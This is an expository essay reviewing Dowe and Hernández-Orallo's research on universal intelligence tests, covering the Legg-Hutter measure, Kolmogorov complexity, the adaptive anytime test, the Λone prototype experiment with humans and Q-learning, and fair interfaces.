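# Dowe and Hernández-Orallo on the limits of a universal intelligence test

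## What does a universal intelligence test have to do?

A universal intelligence test is meant to give the same tasks to every kind of agent. An agent is anything that takes the test, such as a person, an animal, a program, a group, or a hybrid like a person with an internet connection. Psychologists test children and comparative psychologists test apes, but they use different tests, and it is hard to say whether two tests measure the same ability. David L. Dowe, of Monash University in Australia, and José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain, wanted one test for all agents, including machines that nobody has built yet.

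People disagree about whether a universal intelligence test is possible. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2014) instead ask the question in their title, *How universal can an intelligence test be?* They hold that universality comes in degrees, depending on how much the tester assumes about the agent and the means of communicating with it. The article appeared in *Adaptive Behavior*, online in November 2013 and in print in February 2014.

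*On the universality of cognitive tests*, a May 2013 preprint by Dowe and Hernández-Orallo on the same question, begins with three people who had difficulty communicating. Stephen Hawking could no longer speak and relied on speech equipment and on assistants who could follow his facial cues, so a conventional intelligence test would have put him at a severe disadvantage. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, and those around her believed she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. People believed the same of Scott Routley until brain scans showed that he could hear questions and answer yes or no through mental imagery. All three could apparently hear perfectly well, but their replies were slow or came in a form that nobody was looking for. If humans can miss the intelligence of other humans, they will presumably do worse with molluscs, plants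 and unfamiliar software.

### Why not give everyone an IQ test?

In 2011, after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their systems human IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that someone had already tried this, and that the result counted against testing machines this way.

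*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of roughly 960 lines of Perl code, written as a third-year undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester's work. The program guesses a question's type by searching for keywords such as "next" and "sequence". For a number series, it then checks a few common patterns, such as constant differences, constant ratios and Fibonacci sequences. For questions about missing parts of words, it searches a word list by brute force. It had no method for most other question types, and when it could not process a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score of a random guesser. Across twelve tests it scored between 59 and 112.5, with a mean of 96.27, compared with about 100 for the average human. It did worst on tests heavy in language and general knowledge.

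"Passing" slightly overstates the result, since a human retyped most of the questions into a format the program could read. But the argument doesn't require the program to have worked unaided. Nobody thinks this program is intelligent, so a test that places it near the human average must be measuring something else when the subject is a program. A program can be good at number series without having any of the many other abilities that tend to accompany that skill in people.

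Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that picking harder questions would turn the IQ test into a CAPTCHA, the kind of distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Testers would select questions because current machines fail them, and would have to replace the questions whenever machines improved. Such a test would distinguish humans from current software, but it would not measure intelligence.

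They have a second objection, which seems to me the deeper one for a general theory of testing.

An IQ score places a person within a population, and psychologists judge how hard an item is by how many people in that population fail it. Machines have no such population, because nobody can say what an average machine is, and a programmer can easily write a program that fails the easy items and passes the hard ones. The difficulty of an item therefore has to be derived from the item itself. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo still recommend IQ tests for humans. A tester needs a universal test when nothing is known about the subject, but such a test is slower and less precise.

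Their alternative is to define the ability mathematically first and derive the test from the definition. Psychologists and AI researchers have mostly gone the other way, building the test and letting it settle what the ability is. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the early makers of thermometers, who did not know exactly what temperature was. (Thermometers turned out fine, one might object. But nobody had to worry about a liquid that had learned to imitate heat.)

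An early test based on this approach was Hernández-Orallo's C-test of the late 1990s, which consists of letter series graded by the complexity of the simplest program that generates them. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a forward sequence with a backward one. Human scores on the C-test correlated strongly with IQ scores, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report with some chagrin that the Perl program then did slightly better on it than humans. So a universal test needs more than a mathematical basis. The definition also has to cover more than completing series, where nothing the agent does changes what comes next.

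### Agents, environments and bananas

An interactive test needs a way to tell the agent what to do, but most agents don't understand instructions. Animal researchers use food instead. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) give a simple example in *Measuring universal intelligence*, which proposed a test that a tester can stop at any moment.

A chimpanzee faces three buttons and three cells. In each round a ball appears in one of the cells at random. If the chimpanzee presses the matching button it gets a banana, otherwise nothing. The chimpanzee is the agent, and the ball, the rule and the bananas together make up the environment. The environment supplies a reward and an observation, the agent acts, and the loop repeats, so the chimpanzee is given the first banana before it has pressed anything. A chimpanzee that has worked out the rule gets a banana every round, while one that presses at random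 gets one in about a third of the rounds.

Formally, an environment is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the probability of each possible next reward and observation. An agent is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of each possible next action. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, and it is general enough to cover mazes, board games and most puzzles.

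In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use this loop to make exact their informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more.

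Dowe and Hernández-Orallo measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen universal machine. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, and the chosen one is called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes its rules.

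The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ over an endless run. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit of complexity, so an environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1024.

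The banana game exceeds the cap on total reward because it never stops giving out bananas. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore rework it for a robot, with prizes that shrink from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. A robot that always presses the matching button has a V of 1. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time, and its V is 1/3.

The preference for simple environments is Occam's razor. An agent that has seen only part of its environment has to guess the rest, and Legg and Hutter want to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simplest explanation that fits. The resulting ranking looks sensible for the simple cases they work through. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation scores higher. AIXI,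 a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run exactly, scores highest. It weighs all computable environments by the same formula and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### A definition that nobody can administer

Legg and Hutter say that this is a definition, not a practical test. The sum has infinitely many terms, and each term needs an endless interaction. K is also uncomputable, because knowing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever finish.

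They do not regard this as a flaw, for a good reason. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, and in practice check for a finite list of regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. The Perl program exploited IQ tests in roughly this way. On this view, it is better to keep the full definition and approximate it, for instance by running the agent in a random sample of environments.

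Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered a practical test that samples finitely many environments, limits the length of each interaction and replaces Kolmogorov complexity (K) with something computable. The weighting is still a problem because, on their rough count, the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less carry about 95% of the total weight, and all the more complex ones share the remaining 5%. A genius who was careless with trivial problems would score badly. Bill Hibbard had suggested dropping all environments below some level of complexity, but it isn't clear where to draw the line, and weak agents need easy problems to get meaningful scores.

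Many environments are also useless for telling agents apart. One that always returns the same observation and the same reward has a very short program, so it gets a large weight, and every agent does equally well in it. Others contain dead ends, after which nothing the agent does matters. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult either. All its complexity might appear only after one exact sequence of n two-way choices, which an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 2^n chance of making.

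The disagreement about time is more philosophical. The formula counts turns, not seconds, so an agent that takes a year over each move can score the same as one that answers immediately. Legg and Hutter defend this. They argue that if limited resources are a fact about the world, the definition doesn't need to include them. If a new kind of computer removed those limits, they say, it would be odd to deny that the enormously powerful machines that followed were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as important but separate from intelligence, and point out that their measure favours agents that learn from little data.

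Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that ignoring time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because blind exhaustive search becomes acceptable. They add that a system that finds a decent action quickly and improves it later seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing for a long time. Legg and Hutter's position is coherent as a definition, but testers can't adopt it because they have to decide how long to wait for an answer.

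### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the machine that runs the programs. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long strings. But K is in an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a difference in bits multiplies the weight, and ten bits can change it about a thousandfold. Most of the weight is also on the shortest programs, where a few bits matter most. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

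In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They use a close variant of the measure that discounts later rewards. Suppose AIXI is built on an ordinary reference machine, and consider an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some universal machine gives this one environment nearly all the weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

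The same trick can also raise scores. For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. That machine gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. Their theorems don't show that switching between two everyday programming languages would reorder real agents, and Legg and Hutter's guess about simple machines could still be right. We lack a definition of "natural" that would settle the question. Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because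 somebody still has to choose the standard. The reference machine is therefore part of the test, and a score means little unless testers say which machine they used.

### What the formula takes for granted

Even with the sums cut short and the machine fixed, using the formula means assuming that the agent can perceive the environment's symbols and that the tester can recognise the agent's responses as actions. This assumption is harmless for a program with a documented input and output. But it skips the whole difficulty of testing Kate Allatt before anyone noticed her blinking, when she would have counted as an agent that did nothing.

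Legg and Hutter also assume that the agent wants the reward, since they define its goal as getting as much reward as possible. But if the reward is a banana, a real chimpanzee that isn't hungry will score much like one that cannot learn the rule. With a plant or an unknown program, the tester may not know what would work as a reward.

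## How does the authors' anytime test deal with unknown ability and speed?

Even if the agent can perceive its environment and wants the reward, the tester doesn't know how capable it is, or whether it needs a microsecond or an hour to make a move. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose a test that adjusts its difficulty and speed to suit the agent as it runs. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

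The test keeps Legg and Hutter's basic idea of combining an agent's rewards across many environments. Much of the article is about making that idea workable, and each change is meant to fix a particular fault.

### Environments worth testing in

Besides sampling environments and limiting the agent's time in each, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure called Ktmax:

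Ktmax(μ, n) = min [ length of p + log(longest response time of p) ]

Here p is any program that produces the environment μ, and the response time is the number of computing steps p needs to answer one action. Only the first n actions count. If the logarithm is base 2, a 20-bit program that never needs more than 1,024 steps to answer has a Ktmax of at most 30. Each doubling of the response time adds one bit and so halves the environment's chance of selection. An agent is therefore unlikely to have to wait hours between moves.

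The limit n is needed because some environments keep getting slower. For example, if the reward at step i depends on whether i is prime, the calculation takes longer as i grows, and without a limit the complexity would be infinite.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require environments to be reward-sensitive. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must still have two different courses of action, of at most n steps, that would earn different total rewards. Irreversible mistakes are still allowed, so an agent may walk through the wrong door and never get back, as long as its actions continue to affect its rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe rejected the stricter requirement that every situation stay reachable, because many real environments have mistakes that can't be undone. Draughts fails even the weaker condition, since a player in some positions will lose whatever they do. It would meet the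 condition if a loss after 45 moves scored higher than a loss after 25.

Legg and Hutter capped the total reward at 1, so an agent's average reward per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Without the cap, an agent could raise its total just by acting often, because no reward was negative. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore let each reward range from −1 to 1, use the average, and require environments to be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of 0.

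The chimpanzee's banana game isn't balanced, since random pressing wins a third of the time. In a balanced variant, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the three cells. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, the black ball's −1 and the empty cell's 0. The balls appear in only four of the six possible arrangements, and two of those have the white ball in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2, while one that sticks to the second or the third averages −1/4. Random pressing averages 0. (A negative reward needn't be a punishment. An ape could get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling one and two for a high one.)

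Averaging rewards would let an agent inflate its score by acting at random until its average happened to be positive and then stopping. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer of an agent's rewards if it stops acting before its time is up. For example, if it makes ten moves in the first half of its time and then none, only the first five rewards count.

### Letting the agent set the difficulty

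These changes give a usable test, but the tester still has to decide how many environments to use and how long to spend in each. A thousand steps are usually enough in an environment of complexity 5 but typically too few in a very complex one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered correcting the scores with a function of complexity and time, but expected that people would always dispute any such function. If the tester chose settings in advance to suit each agent, the scores would not be comparable. The test therefore has to adapt during the session, using the same rule for every agent.

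Psychologists already use computerised adaptive tests, which typically begin with questions of middling difficulty. With an unknown agent, nobody knows what middling is. The version that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend, Definition 18 in their article, therefore starts at the bottom. It uses a complexity level ξ, which begins at 1, and a time slot τ, which begins at one microsecond. The test then repeats four steps:

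1. Pick a balanced, reward-sensitive environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ that the agent has not met before. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
2. Let the agent play until the time slot runs out, and record its average reward.
3. Add ξ × reward / 2 to ξ.
4. Add τ / 2 to τ.

The score is the average of the recorded rewards at the moment the tester stops.

The test gives an agent harder environments when it does well and easier ones when it does badly. At a complexity of 8, for example, a reward of 0.5 raises the level to 10 and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6. The change is proportional to the reward because a fixed step would let an agent cheat. It could score nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 in the next to bring the level back down, and keep an average near 0.5 without ever facing anything hard. Under the proportional rule, an agent must lose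 about as much reward to go back down a level as it gained by climbing it. The test also bans repeats so that an agent can't memorise an environment and play it again.

The test starts with short time slots because the tester can't assume the agent works at any particular speed. Each slot is 50% longer than the one before, so the slots soon reach a time scale that suits the agent.

Definition 18 scores an agent by its average reward, which leaves out the difficulty the agent reached, although Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the result in their 2013 preprint as a measure of how far an agent can get in complexity and speed. The level ξ couldn't serve as the score by itself, because even a random agent climbs once it has used up the simple environments. But if an agent settles at one level, it must be losing about as much as it wins, so its average reward drifts towards zero as the test continues.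 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect capable agents to avoid this because complex environments also contain simple patterns that an agent can exploit, but they note that this still needs confirming for Ktmax.

### What the clock does to a slow agent

Speed matters less the longer the test runs, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say, but the effect is much weaker than their claim suggests. They don't work through an example, though the rules of Definition 18 make it easy to do so.

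An agent that needs one second to act, but plays perfectly whenever it has the time, scores 0 in the first 35 environments. Their time slots last 1 microsecond, then 1.5, then 2.25 and so on, and the 35th is still just short of a second. These environments take less than 3 seconds in total, but their zeros stay in the average permanently. An hour allows 52 complete environments, so even with a reward of 1 in each of the other 17, the agent averages 17/52, or about 0.33. That figure is generous, because the agent has time for only one action in the first of those 17.

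The benefit of lengthening the test grows very slowly. Each environment takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the test's length.

| Length of test | Complete environments | Best score at 1 second per action | Best score at 1 millisecond per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 42 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 1 hour | 52 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 1 day | 60 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
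| 1 year | 74 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| about 10^56 seconds | 350 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

The slow agent also misses the easiest environments. In slides on the article, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count 256 environments of complexity 8 or less, and the count halves with each bit removed. So the 35 missed environments would include all those of complexity 5 or less. This hardly matters for a person, but it could matter a lot for a slow animal that could only have managed the simplest environments.

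Hernández-Orallo and Dowe knew that slow agents would score zeros, and they want speed to count. As a result, a single score mixes ability with speed. A score of 0.33 could come from a flawless agent that needs a second per move or from a mediocre one that needs a microsecond. The size of the penalty also depends on an arbitrary starting time. They mention the Planck time, about 10^−43 seconds, as the smallest possible start, but suggest a microsecond as more practical. If the test started at the Planck time, the one-second agent would miss 245 environments and score 0.06 after an hour of perfect play.

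They also say that a tester who knows something about the agent can change the starting values. Starting at one second would remove this agent's penalty. But the agent would then be taking a different test from everyone else, and they made the test adaptive to avoid that. Starting everyone at one second would keep the scores comparable, but an agent that needs an hour per move would then face the same kind of penalty.

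Their Definition 19 measures each slot in steps instead of time. The number of steps starts at 1 and grows by half with each environment, so the agent isn't penalized for being slow. The tester has to wait longer, though, and an agent that takes a minute over each move would complete only seven environments in an hour. The change also makes blind exhaustive search acceptable, as it was under Legg and Hutter's definition.

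Their best suggestion is to run the test both with and without the clock. An agent that scored poorly with the clock but well without it would probably be intelligent but slow. They also mention reporting intelligence and speed as a pair of scores, which seems more informative than any choice of starting value, though it would no longer give a single ranking.

### Twenty people and a lookup table

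The 2010 article contains no experiments. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and corrects the table as it goes.

Each environment was a set of three to nine cells, linked at random by the available actions. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells, both repeating the same sequence of moves from different starting points. Good left a positive reward in its cell and Evil a negative one, and the agent collected the reward in the cell it moved to. To do well, an agent had to work out which character was which and then learn where Good would go next. Since Good and Evil followed the same pattern, an agent that moved at random averaged a reward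 of 0.

The people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each played seven environments, one of each size, with 20 steps in the smallest and 80 in the largest. The experimenters planned for about 20 minutes per person. Q-learning took the same 20 tests.

Both sides could see the contents of every cell, and neither knew at the start which character was Good. People saw coloured squares on a screen, with neutral symbols for the characters because a skull, for example, would have identified Evil. A green circle with an upward arrow meant a positive reward, and a red one with a downward arrow meant a negative one. Insa Cabrera explains in a master's thesis on the prototype, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), that the screen showed no running total because knowing the score might motivate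 some people and discourage others.

Q-learning received strings such as 101|000|010, which describes three cells. Each cell's three digits show whether Good, Evil and the agent are there, so here Good and the agent share the first cell and Evil is in the third. Insa Cabrera wrote this description specially because the program's original observations were unsuitable for Q-learning's table.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.506). The number of cells had no significant effect on scores either, but the complexity of Good and Evil's pattern did. Both people and Q-learning scored lower when the pattern was more complex, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.44 respectively. So the measure of difficulty was somewhat related to how difficult agents found the task.

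A non-significant difference in a study of 20 people doesn't prove that the people and Q-learning performed equally well. But an intelligence test shouldn't need a large sample to distinguish university researchers from Q-learning, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say they do not consider very intelligent.

### Why the people didn't win

This may be partly because the set-up favoured Q-learning. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, each in 1,000 sessions on random environments, and kept the best.

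Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give further reasons in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Λone is the prototype's name). The environments were small enough for Q-learning to store much of what it needed in its table. Good and Evil did not react to the agent, and there was no noise. Each exercise was also independent of the others, so people couldn't reuse what they had learned, a skill in which one would expect them to have an advantage.

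They also point out that the prototype did not adapt. The researchers fixed the sizes and numbers of steps beforehand, kept the difficulty the same however well the agent played, and did not use growing time slots. The experiment therefore tested the environments and interfaces, but not the algorithm of Definition 18.

Adapting the difficulty would probably not have been enough. The participants already found some of the harder patterns very difficult, and longer sessions would probably help Q-learning more, since it learns slowly. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps in an environment with eight cells, and it ended at about 0.625. A trivial agent that already knew which character was Good, and moved to Good's cell whenever it could, scored close to 0.5. One that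 could also foresee Good's next move scored about 0.83. Results were similar across 200 more environments. Chasing Good earns much of the available reward in these environments, so a more intelligent agent has limited room to score higher.

The 2011 comparison attributes most of the problem to how the test generates environments. Drawing them at random with a preference for simplicity gives very simple patterns and almost never produces rich interaction, such as with other agents that respond to the test-taker. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) followed this up by putting several learning algorithms into shared environments where they had to compete or cooperate.

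### Was the prototype universal anyway?

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude in the preprint that the prototype failed to measure intelligence properly, but that the results don't show that it lacked universality. This is correct given their definition of a universal test, which is one that sets every agent the same task through an interface that suits it. The people and the program did get the same task. A test can be universal in this sense without measuring intelligence, and a test of how quickly agents can press a button might be an example.

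Still, the conclusion is limited. Only two kinds of agent took the test, and no animal did, so the experiment can't show that the prototype was universal either. In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also used a stricter standard. They wrote that a test might work for humans and for machines separately but be useless for placing them on the same scale, in which case it would not be a universal intelligence test. The prototype seems to have failed by that standard.

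The way the researchers judged the test is also awkward, because Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted a definition to shape it, not experience with particular test-takers. When people and Q-learning scored about the same, the researchers rejected the test because they already believed that people are more intelligent. They were surely right, and the prototype left out enough of the theory that they could reject it and keep the definition. But a complete version might also produce a ranking that nobody expected, and testers would then have to decide whether to believe it.

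## Can every agent get the same task through its own interface?

The prototype gave people and Q-learning the same exercises through different interfaces. An interface translates between a task's abstract symbols and what a particular agent senses and does. In their preprint, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a universal test as one task with infinitely many possible interfaces.

The tester therefore decides on the abstract task before considering how to present it to a chimpanzee or a program. Some researchers in animal cognition already work this way, starting with a formal class of grammars and then looking for a way to test whether a given species can recognise it. The tester should aim to give a score even to an agent that obviously lacks the ability (the preprint's example is a flea solving sudokus).

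The interface of a human intelligence test is easy to overlook because it suits humans so well. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) point out in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* that many of these tests ask for the next item in a sequence and never tell the test-taker which answers were right. An animal, a small child or a program could fail such a test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Humans can also be given an unsuitable interface, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo liken testing humans with sequences of bits to testing machines with material designed for human senses. In zoos and aquariums, researchers often ask the curators which kinds of interaction and reward suit an individual animal.

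### What counts as a fair interface?

If one agent's display reveals part of the solution and another's doesn't, the two agents are not taking the same test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore require that an interface neither add information about the task nor hide any. One mathematical version of this condition, which they take from *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández Orallo, Dowe and Hernández Lloreda, 2014), is that the interface should be a bijection, or one-to-one mapping. Each situation in the task then has exactly one display, and each display stands for exactly one situation, so anyone who knew the mapping could recover the situation from its display.

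Requiring only that an interface lose no information is too weak. Suppose the task is to add a and b, and the interface shows (a + b, a) instead of (a, b). For 3 and 4, the agent sees (7, 3). No information is lost, because the agent can recover b by subtracting the second number from the first. But the first number is now the answer, so an agent can get full marks by copying it, without being able to add.

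A one-to-one mapping can also make a task much harder. An interface could give each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9 its own code number in shuffled order, so that 3 and 4 might appear as 58. This display loses no information either, but the agent has to learn the codes one by one, which turns the exercise into a test of memory.

The agent's responses also need translating, and the interface can solve the task for the agent there too. In the chimpanzee's banana game, the interface could relabel the buttons every round so that the first button always stands for the cell with the ball. The relabelling is one-to-one within each round, yet a chimpanzee that always presses the first button gets a banana every time.

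Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that a bijection may itself take computation and that the mapping therefore needs further constraints, but they don't specify them. A simple cap on computation wouldn't work, because adding two digits takes far less computation than drawing almost anything on a screen. A better rule might forbid the interface from doing any of the task's work, but somebody would have to decide which work that is. One of the preprint's examples is adding two numbers below 10 in unary notation, where 3 is three strokes and 4 is four. If the answer is also in unary, the agent only has to copy all the strokes. With ordinary digits, it has to know how to add, so the two displays require different abilities even though both seem fair.

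The amount of computation a mapping takes is also a poor measure of how much it helps the agent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that turning the prototype's string of digits into its picture takes little computation, but that people would typically score much better with the picture.

Fairness therefore seems to depend on someone's judgement about which ability the test is meant to measure. Comparative psychologists make such judgements whenever they design an experiment. A test that selects its own interfaces can't rely on them, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want the test to search for the interface that gives the agent its best score. If the only condition were that the interface be one-to-one, a thorough search would eventually find a display that gives away the answer and select it over all those that don't.

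### Time to act, time to look and resolution

No automatic test could search through every possible arrangement of objects such as cages, cups, ropes and peanuts. The preprint therefore fixes the milieu, the medium through which tester and agent communicate, such as a screen or a sound channel. The test varies only the settings within it.

Two of these settings concern time: working time is how long the agent has to act, and exposition time is how long the information stays available. The anytime test varies only working time. Testers usually neglect exposition time unless they are studying memory, but an agent that gets too little of it may miss something essential. Someone listening to a foreign language, for example, may need slower speech or a repetition.

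Dowe and Hernández-Orallo illustrate exposition time with Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. They say he can note the locations of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for only 60 milliseconds, while many people would struggle to locate even one. Someone guessing the order of nine hidden numerals would be right, on average, once in 362,880 tries.

The experiment that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo cite was easier than recalling nine numerals shown for 60 milliseconds. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) showed five numerals on a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Subjects then had to touch the squares in numerical order. The accuracy of the chimpanzee Ayumu hardly changed as the time got shorter, while that of his mother, Ai, and of nine university students fell. He was significantly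 more accurate than the students at 430 and 210 milliseconds. The 60-millisecond figure for nine numerals matches a later video that Gizmodo's *This chimp will kick your ass at memory games* describes.

Ayumu also had far more practice. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) put his accuracy at about 79% for 210-millisecond displays and found that two humans matched it after practising. The original experiment therefore doesn't establish that young chimpanzees have better memories than people, but it still shows why exposition time matters. A tester who used only the shortest display would have placed the students well below Ayumu, while the gap at 650 milliseconds was not significant. Practice also affected performance, and the preprint's time and resolution settings don't cover it.

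Resolution is the level of detail at which information appears. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use dolphin sounds as an example because a single recording carries information at several resolutions. Dolphins communicate with whistles and whines, and they locate objects by the echoes of their clicks (echolocation). A listener who averages the sound over long stretches may follow the whistles but blur the clicks, which may be audible in fragments too short to contain a whole whistle.

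Finding the right resolution is different from finding a pattern in the signal, although an agent usually has to do both. A program that can't read the distorted letters of a CAPTCHA may still be good at solving problems that use letters, so a test of that ability should use letters the program can read.

Sometimes the tester wants to measure speed, as with reaction times, and then the time limit is part of the task. If the tester wants to measure the ability to sort numbers regardless of speed, the time limit is part of the interface, and the test has to adjust it to suit the agent. Time and resolution also affect each other, since an agent may need longer to process a more detailed display.

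### The best score counts

The preprint calls a choice of time and resolution settings a configuration, and defines the universal score as:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of lim(τ→∞) Υ(π, M, θ, τ)

Here π is the agent and M is the class of tasks that defines the ability. Θ is the set of configurations under consideration, and θ is one of them. Υ is the agent's score on a non-universal test that uses tasks from M in configuration θ and lasts for a time τ. Legg and Hutter used Υ for their own measure, but here it can be the score on any suitable test. The limit is the value the score approaches as the test gets longer, and the maximum is the highest of these values across all configurations. So the tester tries every configuration for as long as it takes and keeps the agent's best result.

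Legg and Hutter's measure can serve as Υ once a tester limits it to a sample of environments and a time τ. Several finite tests in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's 2010 article could also serve. One of them, Definition 17, is a natural choice because it already uses physical time. The agent plays in each of m environments for a fixed time, and the score is its average reward, corrected for time and difficulty.

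Definition 17 doesn't fit perfectly, though. Increasing τ gives the agent more time in each environment but adds no new environments, so the tester would also have to increase m to cover more of M. Definition 17 also needs the disputed correction that the anytime test avoids by adapting.

Taking the maximum would help the slow agent from the anytime test, which needed a second per move and averaged about 0.33 after an hour of perfect play. If Θ includes a configuration that allows a second or more per move, the zeros from faster configurations no longer count, and the agent scores 1, the same as a perfect agent that needs only a microsecond. The score therefore doesn't reflect speed unless the tester makes it part of the task.

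The choice of Θ matters a great deal. Suppose that agent A scores 0.6 with a short display, 0.7 with a long one and 0.95 with a long display of larger symbols. Agent B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 in the same configurations. Their universal scores depend on which of these the tester includes:

| Configurations in Θ | U for agent A | U for agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short display | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
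| Short and long displays | 0.7 | 0.9 | B |
| Short and long displays, and larger symbols | 0.95 | 0.9 | A |

Adding a configuration can raise an agent's score but never lower it. B does badly with larger symbols, but this costs it nothing because its 0.9 still stands. The ranking can reverse all the same, and here it reverses twice. Testers therefore need to report which configurations they tried, just as they need to report the reference machine. (A tester who wanted B to win would know when to stop.)

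### Does a universal test have to adapt?

From this definition, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude in the preprint that universal tests "must be necessarily adaptive". In the abstract of the published article, Dowe and Hernández Orallo likewise argue that tasks, resolution, rewards and communication all have to change according to how the agent reacts and performs. The preprint sketches a general procedure:

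1. Start with an empty history.
2. Choose a task, a configuration and a time slot, taking the history into account.
3. Test the agent for that length of time and record the result.
4. Add the time slot, task, configuration and result to the history.
5. Go back to step 2.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2, for which the preprint offers suggestions but no exact rule. After a good result, the tester would keep the configuration and try a harder or more informative task. After a poor one, the tester could simplify the task or change the configuration, but can't tell from a single poor result which was at fault. Starting each new configuration with a very easy task should help, because a failure would then more likely be due to the configuration. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also suggest starting with configurations that take little time and trying as many resolutions as possible as the time slots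 get longer.

The final score should come from the configuration in which the agent did best. But an agent may do well on easy tasks in one configuration and moderately on hard tasks in another, so the tester needs a common scale to compare the two results. The preprint mentions scoring by difficulty but doesn't explain how to apply it in this procedure.

The equation itself doesn't require adaptation. It requires the tester to consider many configurations, and a fixed schedule can do that. If Θ contains twelve configurations, the tester could give every agent an hour in each, always in the same order, and report the best score. Even an endless list of configurations wouldn't force the tester to adapt. The tester could try the first configuration, then the first two, then the first three, with longer sessions every round. Each configuration would eventually get as much time as anyone could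 ask for, whatever the agent had scored so far. (This assumes that the agent doesn't learn or tire between sessions.)

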